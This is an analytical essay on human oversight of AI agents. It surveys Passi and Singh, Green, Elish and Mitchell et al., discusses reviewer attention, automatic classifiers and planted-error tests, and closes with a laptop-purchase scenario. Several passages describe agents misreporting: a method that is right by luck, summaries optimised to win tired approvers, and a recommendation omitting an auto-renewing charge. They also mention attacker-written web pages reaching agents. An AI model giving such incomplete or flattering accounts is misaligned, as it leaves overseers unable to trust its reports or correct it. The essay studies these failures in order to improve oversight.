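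Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres a second. The group average is 10, and an agent that measures only the third fly also gets 10. If the third fly moves at 14 in the next recording and the others keep the same speeds, the same method gives the wrong average. A reviewer who checks only the first answer would approve a method that was right by luck. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

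Passi and Singh use such cases to support four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding what the system can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output. Control means limiting its tools, data and permitted actions. Intervention means correcting or stopping it in time. They find that builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

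Recording everything agents do does not mean that anyone observes it. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents were asked which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents answered with the names of two cities, after exchanging 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at Brysbaert's average speed.

The lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent labelled whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so lines that did not alternate would reveal a problem. But the plot could still look normal if every label were one video frame off, which can happen when the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. A well-chosen check like this saves a lot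 of reading, but it can miss errors that don't visibly change the plot.

The fieldwork shows how such faults escape notice but not how often, since Passi and Singh give no failure rates. The scientists were testing agents rather than relying on them to finish work, and a team that expects failures and has time to look for them probably notices more than most overseers would.

### Five positions on human oversight

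In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people generally cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, so requiring oversight legitimises flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, point to the official who checks its output and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would require the agency first to justify the system and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then to submit both to public review.

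In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Approval records make it easy to blame the reviewer in this way, because they show who approved an action and when, but not the decisions about defaults, interfaces and staffing that left that person with ten seconds and a one-line prompt.

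In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that developers should design agents around the overseer's attention. Their central claim is that supervising an agent weakens the abilities it requires. People get less practice at the underlying task and become less alert, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired overseers could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

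Mitchell and colleagues propose adding friction at selected moments, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Employers would rotate reviewers, remove output targets and assign oversight to someone who does not benefit from approving the work. They would also plant known errors, and a reviewer who missed one might get a break or further training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on the system. Their position paper does not test the full set of measures.

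Developers who favour automatic checks draw a different conclusion from the same weakness in human attention. A classifier can examine every action without tiring, and Anthropic's classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than the company's testers did. Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks as a supplement, for properties that do not require judgement. The hard cases are actions that are technically safe but not what the user wanted.

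Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility. Builders would let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Deployers would decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and would give those people time and training. Deployers would also secure access to the relevant logs before adopting a system, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure. This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is liable when both sides have done their part and the agent still fails.

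### Where the positions part

The evidence only partly supports Mitchell and colleagues on whether design can restore attention. Planted targets and feedback have improved people's detection in experiments, but forced waiting did not help them find rare targets, and reviewers found no more errors with an interface built for reviewing agents than with the ordinary one. Design also can't easily replace lost expertise. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes asking whether overseers could still do the job without the AI. This test is useful for a lawyer reviewing a contract, but nobody could do an agent's reading unaided in the time available.

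Responsibility for unread text is harder to assign because the text comes from several sources. The builder writes the tool descriptions and decides what the interface displays. The deployer owns the outdated instruction file. An attacker may have written the web page, though the builder and deployer decide how much damage it can cause. Passi and Singh's approach would assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm, which makes the overseer responsible for very little of the text. Contract law still holds the company to the deal, because it protects outsiders who could not have known how the company works. The two approaches are compatible if the company bears the loss and does not pass it on to the employee who approved the deal.

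Whether a weak human check is better than none depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are harmful, and a reviewer catches 14 of the 100, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. If the agent would otherwise have run unsupervised, the reviewer has prevented 14 harmful decisions. Green considers an organisation that would not have adopted the agent without a reviewer to point to. In that case, the arrangement has allowed 86 harmful decisions, which have to be weighed against the agent's benefits and the mistakes people would have made without it.

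A weak check can also replace a strong one. Suppose the organisation drops an automatic check because a person now reviews everything. If the automatic check would have caught 80 of the 100 harmful decisions, the organisation now prevents 66 fewer of them. The case for keeping a weak check is strongest when it is added to stronger ones and its catch rate is published, so that nobody mistakes it for the main safeguard. Even then, it has to catch enough to justify the reviewer's time.

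### A purchase approved from one paragraph

Suppose a manager asks an agent to buy 40 laptops. The agent reads suppliers' websites, their terms and the company's purchasing policy, then writes a paragraph recommending one supplier. The paragraph accurately gives the price of €36,000, the three-year warranty and delivery within a week, but it omits a support plan in the supplier's terms that renews automatically at €4,800 a year. The manager clicks "approve", and the agent places the order.

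| Standard | What the manager has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, if it applied | A way to refuse or stop the purchase | Enough information to monitor the agent and interpret its advice |
| ICO's draft criteria, if the decision were about a person | Authority to refuse before the decision takes effect | The data behind the recommendation |
| Contract law | Authority to commit the company | Usually nothing |
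| Passi and Singh | Intervention and some control | Knowledge and observation |
| Mitchell and colleagues | One clear decision | A view recorded beforehand, and tests with planted errors |
| Green | A formal role | Evidence that managers catch bad purchases this way |

Article 14 would probably not cover this purchase because the agent is not high-risk, and the ICO's criteria would probably not cover it because the decision is not about a person. The law most likely to matter requires the least of the manager, and the company would probably owe the €4,800. If the manager approved job rejections based on similar paragraphs, the ICO's criteria would apply, and the approvals would probably not meet them.

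Sending the manager the whole log would not realistically help. The company could have software enforce the spending limit and the list of approved suppliers, since neither needs judgement. Before seeing any recommendation, the manager could write down what would rule out a purchase, such as a three-year cost above €40,000 or a contract that renews automatically. The agent would then have to address each point and link to the clause that supports its answer. The support plan would be ruled out because it renews automatically, and the manager could confirm this by reading one clause. This process could still miss a term that nobody had thought to ask about.

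The company would also need to check whether its managers open the links. It could occasionally send them a summary with a planted error and cancel the order if they approved it. If managers caught 15 of 20 such errors, their catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. More tests would narrow that interval.

Responsibility would also be easier to assign. If the agent wrongly reported that the contract did not renew, the fault would lie mainly with the agent's builder, or with the company if it had ignored the product's known limits. If the company had given the manager 30 purchases to approve in an hour, the company would be at fault. It would be fair to blame the manager only if they had seen the renewal clause, had the time and authority to refuse, and approved the purchase anyway.
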